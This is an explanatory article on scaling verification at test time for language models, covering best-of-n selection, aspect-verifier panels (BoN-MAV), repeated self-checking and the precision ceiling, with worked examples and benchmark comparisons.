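# Scaling verification at test time: multiple verifiers, aspect checks and rubrics

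## How a system generates, checks and chooses answers

Test-time compute is the computation a language model uses to answer a question, as distinct from the computation used to train it. A developer who wants better answers can train a better model, or keep the model's weights unchanged and use more computation on each question. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) calls the second approach test-time scaling.

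How much extra compute helps depends heavily on the task. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget of frontier models from 1 million to 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and performance on software engineering benchmarks rose by about 25%. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. The institute's explanation is that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has just written.

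A system can use the extra compute for one long attempt or for several separate ones. OpenAI used parallel compute for gpt-5-thinking-pro, a ChatGPT setting of its earlier GPT-5 model. Separate attempts produce several candidate answers, and the system must choose one to submit. Any compute used to generate more candidates is unavailable for examining the existing ones more thoroughly.

### Generators, verifiers and rubrics

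A grade-school problem from *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Tim cancels a cable package that costs 60 dollars a month. He replaces it with Netflix for 10 dollars and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost 10 dollars each but are 20% off when bundled. How much does he save? The bundle costs 16 dollars, so the three services cost 26 and he saves 34. A language model overlooked the word "each", priced the bundle at 8 dollars and answered 42.

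The generator is the model that produces answers, and each answer is called a candidate. The generator picks its words partly at random, so a second request may well return 34 instead of 42. A verifier is anything that judges a candidate, such as another model, a test, or a ten-line program that works out Tim's bill. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) described an early version of this pairing in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They trained one model to write solutions and a second to judge them, and labelled the training solutions right or wrong by the final answer alone.

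Suppose the generator calculates Tim's bill four times and answers 42, 34, 42 and 50, where 34 is correct. In best-of-n, a verifier scores each candidate and the system submits the one with the highest score, so the system is right if 34 scores highest. Self-consistency uses no verifier and submits the most common answer, here 42, which is wrong. Coverage, also written pass@N, is the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct, regardless of which one the system submits. These four candidates count as a success at pass@4 because 34 is among them.

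Verifiers built from language models differ in how they reach a verdict. A reward model learns from labelled or preference data to give an answer a numerical score; the one that Zhang and colleagues tested gave the answer 42 a score of 0.999 out of 1. An LLM judge is a language model that gets no special training, only a prompt such as "Is 42 correct? Answer yes or no." A generative verifier writes out its checking before it gives a verdict. On Tim's bill, it recomputed the bundle as 20 dollars less 20%, found 16 where the solution had 8, and gave a score of 0.0015. Unlike a reward model that returns one fixed number, a generative verifier can examine the same answer many times and average the results, because its written check varies from run to run.

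On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Zhang and colleagues used a generative verifier to raise the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. They compared verifiers on the same candidate answers, so the differences come from the checking alone. Prompted judges generally did worse than trained verifiers on these reasoning tasks. However, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* that trained reward models often fail outside the domains of their training data.

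A rubric is a written list of criteria that the verifier applies. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score an answer on several dimensions, from atomic ones, which break quality down into yes-or-no items. *Rubricon* (2026), which presents a method for writing rubrics automatically, weights each yes-or-no item and combines the results into one normalized score. A rubric for Tim's bill might give three points for charging for both bundled services, two for applying the discount to the bundle only, and one for subtracting the total from 60. The solution that ends in 42 fails the first item and passes the other two, so it scores 3 out of 6.

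### More verifiers, more passes, more criteria

Once a system has generated candidate answers, it can add checking in three ways. It can add verifiers. *Multi-Agent Verification* (Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du, 2025) uses aspect verifiers, which are language models that each approve or reject a single aspect of an answer, such as its arithmetic or its logic. It can add passes, asking the same verifier the same question several times and averaging the results. Or it can add criteria, so that one verifier answers several narrow questions about a candidate instead of one broad one. Real systems combine these methods, which multiplies the number of verifier calls. Sixteen candidates, three criteria and four passes require 192 calls if each call covers one criterion for one candidate. A fair comparison between methods therefore has to be compute-matched, meaning that each method uses the same total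 compute, including the compute used for checking.

The three forms remove different errors. If a judge overlooks the word "each" on two passes out of ten, repeating the check and taking a majority vote will fix the error. If it overlooks the word on eight passes out of ten, repetition makes the result worse, because the majority is wrong nearly every time. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured both kinds of error in models that rank their own answers. More compute made the rankings steadier, but some wrong answers still outranked right ones at the largest budgets they tried.

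A separate criterion ("does the solution charge for both bundled services?") might catch an error that repetition cannot, because it directs the judge to the word it skipped. A different model might also catch the error, unless it tends to miss the same things. *Rubricon* recommends using the fewest criteria that are sufficient, since each one uses compute and adds some of the verifier's noise.

### Coverage and selection

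For a system to submit a correct answer, a correct candidate has to exist and the system has to choose it. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes this as a product:

P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(the system chooses it, given that it exists)

Coverage can only rise with more candidates. Selection can get harder, because the wrong candidates accumulate as well.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model of the time, to generate 10,000 answers to each of 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples, rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. The share of problems for which the system would have submitted the right answer barely changed. Brown and colleagues tried a majority vote, the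 top pick of a reward model, and a vote weighted by reward-model scores, and the largest gain over that range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. In Iyengar's re-analysis of the same samples, majority voting stays near 43%, so for more than half of the problems the samples included the right answer but the vote chose a different one.

Voting stalls because the right answer to a hard problem may turn up in only one sample out of a hundred, and an answer that rare never becomes the most common. The reward model's failure is harder to explain, because there seems to have been sound reasoning for a verifier to find. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the worked solutions behind correct answers, on the easier GSM8K problems, and judged the reasoning sound in over 90% of them.

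Reliable automatic tests remove the difficulty of selecting a correct answer. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues, Brown and colleagues raised the share of issues DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. But they selected solutions using the same tests the benchmark uses for grading, so whenever an attempt passed, it was certain to be selected. A programmer fixing a new bug doesn't have such tests.

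When a model has to write its own tests, it again fails to solve some tasks for which it has generated a correct program. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) separates the losses due to the tests from those due to the selection rule for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, with up to 500 candidate programs per task. On the benchmark BigCodeBench, about 80% of tasks had a correct program among the candidates. The best possible use of the generated tests would have solved 61.7% of tasks, because correct and incorrect programs often behaved identically on them. The selection rule, CodeT, solved 54.7%. A better rule could therefore gain at most 7 percentage points, and gaining the remaining 18.6 would require better tests.

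Newer models have the same gap. On Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark for agents that carry out multi-step tasks, Buvanesh and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 13.0 points higher on pass@5 than on pass@1, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scores 20.9 points higher. A perfect selector would achieve these full gains with four more attempts. Their proposed selection method still scored an average of 14.3 points below pass@128 in their own experiments on mathematics, code and puzzles, which used two smaller open models choosing among 128 candidates.

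### The precision ceiling

Iyengar gives an exact formula for what an imperfect verifier does to repeated sampling. Take one question and one generator, and let p be the chance that a single sample is correct. The verifier accepts or rejects each candidate. Its true-acceptance rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Define

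a = (true-acceptance rate) × p

s = a + (false-acceptance rate) × (1 − p)

so that a is the chance that a sample is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that the verifier accepts it at all. The system draws N samples and submits one of the accepted candidates at random. If the verifier accepts none, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure. The chance of success is then

S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

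The part in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the N samples. The ratio a/s is the chance that a candidate picked at random from the accepted ones is correct. As N grows, the part in brackets approaches 1 and the chance of success approaches a/s, the precision ceiling.

If p is 0.3 and the true-acceptance rate is 0.9, then a is 0.27. With a false-acceptance rate of 0.2, s is 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41, and the ceiling is about 66%. Lowering the false-acceptance rate to 0.05 reduces s to 0.305 and raises the ceiling to about 89%.

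| Samples | Coverage | Success at false-acceptance rate 0.2 | Success at false-acceptance rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% | 46% |
| 4 | 76% | 58% | 68% |
| 8 | 94% | 65% | 84% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 66% | 88% |
| No limit | 100% | 66% | 89% |

With the weaker verifier, going from 4 to 16 samples raises success from 58% to about 66%, and further samples don't improve it. The stricter verifier reaches 68% with only four samples, more than the weaker one can reach with any number. Success divided by coverage, which measures selection, falls from 76% at 4 samples to 66% at 16 with the weaker verifier, offsetting much of the gain from extra coverage. With a single sample, either verifier slightly lowers success because it rejects one in ten correct answers and has no other answer to choose.

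The ceiling drops on harder questions. If p is 0.05, the stricter verifier's ceiling is about 49%, because wrong candidates outnumber right ones nineteen to one, and accepting 5% of them lets through roughly as many wrong answers as right ones. Coverage also needs the most samples on these questions. Only a false-acceptance rate of zero avoids the problem. A proof checker for formal mathematics guarantees this, and when it fails to confirm a correct proof, the system only needs to draw another sample.

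Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had already shown in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that wrong programs that pass unit tests limit the accuracy resampling can reach, however many attempts are made. They also assigned a penalty to such programs, whereas the formula counts a wrong answer and no answer as equal failures. With this penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten. It could be zero for a weak model when the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the benefit of a right one.

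The formula assumes that the system chooses at random among accepted candidates, but many systems submit the candidate with the highest score. Their ceiling is the precision among the very top scores, which can be above or below a/s. The formula also applies to one question at a time, so using an average solve rate can give a misleading result. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average, which would give 96% coverage at ten tries if all problems were equally hard. Coverage calculated from the measured solve rates of the individual problems is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Iyengar extends the formula to several generators and to verifiers with correlated errors.

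The example also shows how much compute a stricter verifier can use without raising the total. Suppose generating one sample takes 1 unit of compute and one check by the weaker verifier takes c units. Sixteen checked samples then take 16 × (1 + c) units. Four samples with the stricter verifier take no more than that if each strict check takes at most 3 + 4c units. If a weak check takes as much compute as a sample, each strict check can take as much as seven samples and the system still comes out two points ahead, provided the extra checking lowers the false-acceptance rate from 0.2 to 0.05.

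## Twenty aspect verifiers voting on each answer

A system can try to lower its false-acceptance rate by checking each candidate answer with several verifiers, since one verifier may reject a wrong answer that another accepts. In February 2025, Lifshitz and colleagues developed this idea as Multi-Agent Verification (MAV), the general approach of combining verifiers at test time. They tested a specific algorithm called BoN-MAV (best-of-n with multi-agent verification), which uses aspect verifiers that need no extra training. In another version of the work, Lifshitz and colleagues call these goal verifiers.

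### From approvals to a submitted answer

BoN-MAV starts by drawing n candidates from the generator. Each of m aspect verifiers then reads every candidate and answers True or False, and the system submits the candidate with the most approvals. If B_v(o) is 1 when verifier v approves candidate o and 0 when it rejects it, the candidate's score is

Score(o) = (1/m) × (the sum of B_v(o) over all m verifiers)

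Every vote has the same weight. Suppose five verifiers judge four candidate solutions to Tim's cable bill, with answers 42, 34, 42 and 50, and give them 3, 4, 3 and 1 approvals. The scores are 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, so the system submits 34, which is correct. Each solution is scored separately, so 42 gains nothing from appearing twice. If the system added up the approvals for each answer, 42 would win with six. Ignoring agreement lets BoN-MAV choose a rare correct answer over a wrong majority, but it also lets a wrong solution with one extra approval beat an answer that ten other candidates share.

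Lifshitz and colleagues chose yes-or-no votes because scores from separately trained reward models do not combine well. If one model scores from 0 to 1 and another from −20 to 20, the second will dominate the sum. Each additional reward model also needs expensive preference data. They also suggest that language models may be naturally good at binary verdicts because the internet contains many of them, in marked homework and peer reviews for example. They did not test this by asking the same verifiers for graded scores.

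Votes have a similar but milder problem of scale, because a lenient verifier that approves nearly everything counts as much as a strict one that approves only sound work. *FUSE* (2026) presents a way to combine verifiers without labelled data. It criticises earlier rules, including this one, as either reliant on labelled examples or too simple to reflect verifiers' differing abilities and dependencies. Votes are also coarse. Six verifiers can produce only seven different scores, so at least three of any 16 candidates must have the same score, and the formula does not determine which to submit if they tie for first place.

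### Choosing the panel

An aspect verifier combines a base model, an aspect to check and a strategy for checking it. Lifshitz and colleagues wrote ten prompts and ran each on two small 2024 models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-1.5-Flash, for a pool of 20 verifiers. Four of the prompts name a particular aspect (mathematical correctness, logical soundness, factual correctness or unit conversions) and tell the model to go through the solution step by step. The other six check whether the solution is correct in general and vary only the strategy. One requires an immediate yes or no, and the others have the model summarise the solution, explain it differently, test edge cases, look for common mistakes or apply domain knowledge.

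For each benchmark, they then picked the subset of the pool that gave the highest accuracy on validation questions, averaged over all generators. This left six verifiers for MATH, eight for MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge), seven for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and 14 for HumanEval (short Python programs). The method needs no training, but choosing the verifiers requires questions with known answers.

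Some of the choices are odd. The panel for MATH leaves out both verifiers for mathematical correctness but includes one for unit conversions. The panel for Python programs includes both unit-conversion verifiers. A pool of 20 has more than a million subsets, and the validation sets contained only 64 to 100 questions, so chance probably affected which subset scored best. This does not inflate the test scores, which come from separate questions, but it makes it hard to attribute a panel's success to the aspects its verifiers are supposed to check.

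Trimming the pool helped, at least slightly. On MMLU-Pro, the eight selected verifiers scored 0.4 to 2.0 percentage points higher than all 20 did across the four closed generator models. On GPQA, the seven selected verifiers scored zero to four points higher. The full pool used more than twice as many checks, and it scored below self-consistency in three of these eight comparisons.

### Five verdicts on one wrong solution

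Lifshitz and colleagues illustrate why a panel might work by showing five verifiers' verdicts on a wrong answer that Gemini-1.5-Pro gave to a MATH problem. One verifier had to say yes or no without working through the solution, and it approved. Another checked only unit conversions and also approved, because the problem has no units. The other three worked through the solution and rejected it, so the answer scored 2 out of 5.

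A units verifier that approves every solution to a problem without units wastes compute but doesn't change the ranking, because it adds one vote to every candidate. A hasty verifier that approves some wrong solutions and rejects some right ones does more harm, because it can change which candidate wins.

A second example includes the verifiers' reasoning. In this problem, a number is good if inserting a colon turns it into a time on a twelve-hour clock (100 becomes 1:00) and bad otherwise (164, for example). The task is to count the bad numbers between 100 and 200 that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The bad numbers run from 160 to 199, so the answer is 10. The generator treated the first two digits as the hour, listed only 130, 140 and so on up to 190 as bad, and answered 0.

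Four of the five verifiers, all running on Gemini-1.5-Flash, rejected this solution. Three of the four gave reasons, all of them wrong. Two said the list leaves out numbers such as 131 and 132, and the third said it leaves out 106, 117 and 128, but all of these are good numbers (1:31, 1:06 and so on). The verifiers had misread the problem in much the same way as the generator and rejected the solution because its list was incomplete even on that reading. Their votes still helped because BoN-MAV counts only verdicts. The same verifiers could well have rejected a correct solution that counted from 160 to 199.

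Verifiers also disagree about correct solutions. On a GPQA question about gene expression, GPT-4o-mini checked a correct solution for logical soundness and approved it. Gemini-1.5-Flash checked the same aspect with the same strategy and rejected it. Gemini-1.5-Flash agreed that the chosen option explained the observation, but objected to the solution calling it the most likely explanation.

### Results against voting and a reward model

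Lifshitz and colleagues tested BoN-MAV with eight generators, all released before September 2024, and 16 candidates per question. They compared it with self-consistency and with best-of-n using an open 8-billion-parameter reward model, then the best of its size on a standard leaderboard. The scores are now dated, but the differences between methods still help show whether a panel is worth using. The table gives BoN-MAV's accuracy minus that of self-consistency, in percentage points.

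| Generator | MATH | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +4.0 | +11.0 | +4 | +13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.7 | +4.0 | +7 | +13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +7.0 | +3.4 | −2 | +7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | +6.6 | +3.7 | +1 | +10 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | +7.0 | +3.4 | +2 | +1 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | +2.4 | +0.6 | +4 | +4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.7 | +3.3 | +2 | −3 |
| GPT-4o | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0 | −3 |

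BoN-MAV did better than self-consistency in 25 of the 32 cells, tied in one and did worse in six. It never beat self-consistency with GPT-4o, the strongest generator overall. Compared with the reward model, it did better in 21 cells, tied in five and did worse in six. Its largest loss was on HumanEval with Gemma-2-9B, where it reached 32% and the reward model 51%. On MATH with GPT-4o, it reached 76.3% and the reward model 80.7%.

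Many of the individual differences are too small to trust. The test sets had 300 questions each for MATH and MMLU-Pro and 100 each for GPQA and HumanEval, so a single question there is worth a full point. As an example of the noise in such comparisons, Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, measured a gap of 3.2 points between two selection methods on 93 competition problems, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.1 to +8.6. The overall tilt towards BoN-MAV in the table is better evidence than any one cell, although the 32 cells reuse the same questions and verifiers and so are not independent.

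BoN-MAV also uses far more compute than self-consistency in this comparison. On HumanEval, both methods make 16 calls to generate candidates, but BoN-MAV makes another 224 because each of its 14 verifiers checks all 16 candidates.

The panel helped most when the generator was much weaker than the verifiers. On HumanEval, Llama-3.1-8B scored 62% with voting and 75% with the panel. But GPT-4o-mini, which ran eight of the 14 verifiers, solved 86% of the same problems in a single attempt. Having GPT-4o-mini write the programs would therefore have given better results and cost much less.

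MAV has done less well in retests than in the original experiment. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses MAV as a baseline, with 100 candidates per question from Llama 3.3 70B. MAV scored lower than majority voting on MATH500 (81.3% vs. 83.0%) and MMLU-Pro (72.6% vs. 74.4%), the same on college-level MMLU questions, and 0.4 points higher on GPQA Diamond. The paper says MAV doesn't use different verifier models, but Lifshitz and colleagues used two, so it may have tested a narrower version.

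Guan and Du, who also co-wrote the original paper, ran BoN-MAV on newer models with eight candidates and five verifiers. They tested it on two sets of competition mathematics (AIME and HMMT), multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and two chess tasks, finding a legal move and finding a good one. Across three generators and five tasks, BoN-MAV beat self-consistency seven times, tied four times and lost four times. Its clearest gains were with GPT-5.2, including a rise from 66% to 78% on AIME. With Gemini-3.1-Pro it tied on both mathematics sets, though self-consistency already scored 96.7% on AIME, which left hardly any room for improvement.

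### What 256 candidates cost

Lifshitz and colleagues also ran BoN-MAV on MATH with up to 256 candidates from Gemini-1.5-Flash. A single attempt was right 52.7% of the time. Self-consistency and the reward model levelled off at about 61%, while BoN-MAV kept improving, to 69%. The panel's maximum precision was evidently higher than the reward model's.

They then plotted the same results against the total number of queries to generator and verifiers. With six verifiers, each candidate takes seven queries, so when the total is small, BoN-MAV can consider only a few candidates and does worse than both alternatives. When the total is large, it leads clearly because the other two methods gain almost nothing from more candidates. The plot measures queries instead of tokens, so a one-word approval counts as much as a full worked solution.

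This is the paper's best evidence that adding checks can improve accuracy more than drawing additional samples from the same generator, but it doesn't show that checks help more than samples from the best generator available. Five of the six MATH verifiers run on GPT-4o-mini, which solves 69.0% of the MATH test questions in one attempt and 74.7% with 16 attempts and a vote. Generating 256 candidates and checking them with six verifiers takes 1,792 queries, and the resulting system is about as accurate as one query to GPT-4o-mini.

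### Weaker models checking stronger ones

A panel would be more valuable if cheap models could improve a stronger model's answers, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation. Lifshitz and colleagues claim this effect with their two strongest generators. BoN-MAV raised GPT-4o from 68.3% to 76.3% on MATH and Gemini-1.5-Pro from 64.7% to 72.7%, and it beat a single attempt in seven of eight cases.

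The comparison with a single attempt favors BoN-MAV, which had 16 attempts to choose from. Self-consistency with the same 16 attempts took GPT-4o to 77.3% on MATH without any verifier, and it matched or beat the panel on the other three benchmarks. For Gemini-1.5-Pro, the panel beat self-consistency by 0.6 to 4 points. On MATH, however, the verifiers were hardly weaker than the models whose answers they checked. GPT-4o-mini scored 69.0% on a single attempt, higher than either of the supposedly stronger models.

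Guan and Du provide a cleaner case of a weaker model improving a stronger model's results. With voting over eight attempts, GPT-5-mini solved 53.3% of the AIME problems and GPT-5.2 solved 66.0%. When five GPT-5-mini verifiers chose among GPT-5.2's answers, accuracy rose to 78.0%. The verifiers' judgments evidently contained information about the candidates that GPT-5.2's own vote did not capture. On HMMT, the verifiers raised accuracy from 26.9% to 36.6%.

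Such gains may shrink as generators improve. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's solutions and found that stronger generators' errors are harder to detect. Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make surface errors, while strong ones carry an early mistake through a consistent argument. In mathematics, a Qwen2.5-72B verifier accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. If a generator gets a question right 70% of the time and the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers, that increase would lower the precision ceiling from 87% to 73%.

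A weak verifier can sometimes replace a strong one, but usually in cases where neither helps much. When Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers, the difference between them narrowed on very easy questions, on very hard ones and with strong generators. In all three cases, verification added little with either model.

### Models checking their own answers

In another experiment, Lifshitz and colleagues built the whole panel from the model that generated the candidates. Compared with a single attempt, this raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 69.0% to 76.0% on MATH and from 38% to 46% on GPQA. Most of the benefit disappears when the panel is compared with self-consistency instead. Across two models and four benchmarks, the panel beat self-consistency four times, tied once and lost three times, with no difference larger than three points.

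Results on newer models depend on which model checks the answers. Guan and Du found that when GPT-5-mini checked its own answers with BoN-MAV, it beat self-consistency on all five tasks, including by 4.0 points on AIME and 3.2 on HMMT. When Gemini-2.5-Flash did the same, it scored 3.3 points below self-consistency on AIME and 5.4 below on HMMT.

Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, isolated the effect of the choice of checker. Small open models answered each problem four times. When the answers disagreed, a checker examined the distinct ones together in one call, and a fixed rule either picked one or kept the majority answer. With a stronger model as the checker, accuracy rose above majority voting by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points on three benchmarks. When the original solver was the checker, with the same prompt, candidates and rule,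 accuracy fell below majority voting by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points. Self-checking did harm here because the solver approved its own derivations far too readily, whether they were right or wrong, which made its approval weaker evidence than the majority vote it overruled.

A verifier's usefulness depends on its strength and on how different it is from the generator. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks. They measured a verifier's value as the precision ceiling minus the generator's own accuracy. Models gained least from checking themselves and most from verifiers of a different family. Strong models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family.

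BoN-MAV might have done poorly with OpenAI's models partly because many of its verifiers came from the same model family. GPT-4o-mini fills 23 of the 35 places on the four selected panels, and the panels did worst relative to voting when the generator was GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini. But these two were also strong generators for their time, which would produce a similar pattern, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations because it varies both factors together.

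### Varied checks or repeated ones

Lifshitz and colleagues tested whether the benefit of a panel comes only from averaging out random errors. On two benchmarks, they replaced each panel with its single best member and queried that verifier as many times as the panel had members. If averaging were the only benefit, this would work as well as the panel. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Generator | MMLU-Pro, varied panel | MMLU-Pro, one verifier repeated | GPQA, varied panel | GPQA, one verifier repeated |
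|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 66.7 | 66.3 | 42 | 39 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 72.3 | 71.0 | 49 | 55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.0 | 64.7 | 50 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.0 | 59 | 58 |

The varied panel won seven of the eight comparisons, but its average lead on MMLU-Pro was only 1.2 points. On GPQA the results ranged from an eight-point gain to a six-point loss, a plausible spread for 100 questions. With the repeated verifier, Gemini-1.5-Pro reached 55%, higher than with any other method in the study. These results are weak evidence for variety, and they can't be used to tell which kind of variety matters, because the panels mix base models, aspects and strategies while the repeated verifier has one of each.

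Guan and Du ran a similar test with the base model held constant and found a much larger effect. Their verifiers compare two candidates at a time and vote on which is better. Five verifiers with different prompts beat five repetitions of the plain question "which solution is better?" on every task with both generators. On the four tasks scored by accuracy, the lead was 2.0 to 6.3 points with Gemini-3.1-Pro and 4.0 to 13.3 points with GPT-5.2. Asking the plain question five times instead of once added only 0.7 to 3.2 points.

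The two experiments use different baselines, which probably explains some of the disagreement. Lifshitz and colleagues repeated the best verifier on the panel, including its instructions for how to check, while Guan and Du repeated a bare question. Guan and Du's varied prompts tell the model to look for mistakes or go through the solution step by step, so the improvement may come partly from better instructions, which a single well-written prompt could also provide. Comparing their panel with five runs of its best member would test this.

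More structure doesn't always help, either. Agrawal and colleagues had their strong checker fill in a detailed form for each candidate, quoting the facts it relied on and marking whether each condition held. The same model chose better on all three benchmarks, by 0.6, 3.7 and 9.2 points, when it reasoned freely about the same candidates.

### Comparing candidates instead of approving them

In BoN-MAV, each verifier evaluates one candidate at a time. Guan and Du's method, Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments (APT), instead compares candidates in pairs in a knockout tournament. Each verifier votes for the candidate it rates higher on its aspect, or records no preference, and the candidate with more votes advances. Language models often favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so each verifier compares every pair in both orders. If its two verdicts conflict, the system assigns that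 vote at random.

Comparing two solutions can reveal an error that is easy to miss when reading only one. One problem asks for the number of ways to arrange seven numbers around a circle under certain conditions, counting rotations as different. One candidate answered 8 and another 56, after nearly identical reasoning. The missing factor of seven for the rotations is easy to see when the two solutions are side by side, and four of the five verifiers preferred the correct answer, 56.

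With the same aspects and base models, APT scored higher than BoN-MAV in all 15 combinations of generator and task. Guan and Du calculated confidence intervals for ten of these differences, and seven excluded zero. However, APT also uses more compute. With eight candidates and five verifiers, BoN-MAV makes 40 verifier calls, while APT makes 70 that each cover two solutions, so APT reads up to about four times as many input tokens. It is also slower, because each round has to wait for the previous one to finish.

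A better selector can't help when none of the candidates is correct. When Guan and Du gave APT 16 candidates per problem from GPT-5.2 on HMMT, it passed over an available correct answer on only 1.1% of the problems, so additional checking could have gained about one point. On 57.0% of the problems, no candidate was correct, so any larger improvement would have had to come from generation. Better verification could have helped more on Humanity's Last Exam, where the same generator produced a correct answer that was not chosen on 12.7% of questions.

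## One model checking its own answers many times

Lifshitz and colleagues found that a single verifier queried seven or eight times per candidate did almost as well as their panel. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's 2024 model, write 200 answers to each question and then check each of its own answers up to 50 times. They call this method sampling-based search.

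### From 200 answers to one

Each check ends in a yes-or-no verdict on the final answer, and an answer's score is the fraction of checks it passes. An answer that passes 49 of 50 scores 0.98. The system normally submits the answer with the highest score. If the top three score within 5 percentage points of one another and disagree, the model compares each pair 100 times, and the system submits the answer that wins the most pairings.

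In a single check, the model first rewrites the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, giving it the benefit of the doubt. It then goes through the rewritten version sentence by sentence and lists suspicious claims. For each claim, it considers whether the final answer depends on it, tries to prove it, and works out whether correcting it would change the answer. It rejects the solution only if it finds an error that changes the answer or invalidates the argument.

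Checking 200 answers 50 times each takes 10,000 checks per question, and a three-way tie adds 300 comparisons. On AIME, a check produced about 13,000 tokens, so Zhao and colleagues estimate 130 million tokens per question, or about $650 at the prices of the time. Each original answer was limited to 8,192 tokens, so checking took at least 79 times as many tokens as generation. On the other benchmarks, they ran ten checks first, dropped answers that scored below 0.2, and kept at most 15 solutions with the same final answer, which cut token use by about 70%.

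Ranking candidates by their average result over repeated checks can avoid selecting a wrong answer that a majority vote would accept. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models each wrong answer as having a fixed chance of passing each check by a given verifier. A wrong answer with a 0.76 chance would almost always pass a majority vote, but its average would rank it below a correct answer that passes 98% of its checks.

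### Results for Gemini 1.5 Pro

The table shows the number of questions answered correctly. LiveBench is a benchmark that includes math problems and logic puzzles. o1-preview was OpenAI's first publicly available reasoning model.

| Method | AIME 2024 (of 15) | MATH (of 500) | LiveBench Math (of 200) | LiveBench Reasoning (of 140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Self-consistency, 200 answers | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
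| Self-consistency, 1,000 answers | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| Sampling-based search, 200 answers | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| o1-preview, one attempt | 7 | 428 | 131 | 95 |

Each score comes from a single run because the search took so much compute. The search's lead on AIME, 8 to 4, is large but rests on only 15 questions. Even if the search solved every question that voting solved, plus four more, two equally good methods would produce a split that lopsided, in one direction or the other, one time in eight. The search's lead of 22 puzzles on LiveBench Reasoning is stronger evidence.

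The comparison with o1-preview is less secure because it uses published scores. When Zhao and colleagues ran o1-preview themselves, it scored 26% on AIME instead of the published 44%, and 77% on LiveBench Reasoning instead of 67%. The 77% is higher than the search's score of 69%.

On AIME, self-consistency was no more accurate with 10,000 answers than with 50. The search missed seven questions. Four of them had no correct answer among the 200 candidates, so in only three cases did the search fail to select a correct answer that was there.

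The search did not help on every type of question. On LiveBench's Olympiad questions, it scored 22.7%, while self-consistency scored 25.0%. These questions ask for a list of numbers that match formulas to gaps in a proof, and such a list is hard to restate as a theorem.

A cheaper verifier kept some of the benefit. Zhao and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which cost almost 20 times less to run, to check the answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro. They estimate that this cost about as much as voting over 500 answers. With Flash as the verifier, Pro solved 7 AIME questions and 84 puzzles, clearly more than with voting over either 200 or 1,000 answers. On the two larger mathematics sets it scored 456 and 119, no better than with voting.

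### One correct answer in 200

Problem 11 on the AIME exam asks for the number of triples of nonnegative integers (a, b, c) that satisfy

a + b + c = 300

a²b + a²c + b²a + b²c + c²a + c²b = 6,000,000

The left side of the second equation equals 300(ab + bc + ca) − 3abc, so the two conditions together give (100 − a)(100 − b)(100 − c) = 0. At least one number must therefore be 100, and the other two must add up to 200. There are 201 ways to do this for each of the three positions, or 603 in total. This counts (100, 100, 100) three times instead of once, so the answer is 603 − 2 = 601.

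Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 601 in only one of its 200 solutions. In 124 of them it answered 1, which is the result of finding only the triple (100, 100, 100).

| Final answer | Solutions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 601 (correct) | 1 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 11 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 14 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 124 | 0.36 |
| Nine other answers | 19 | 0.22 or less |

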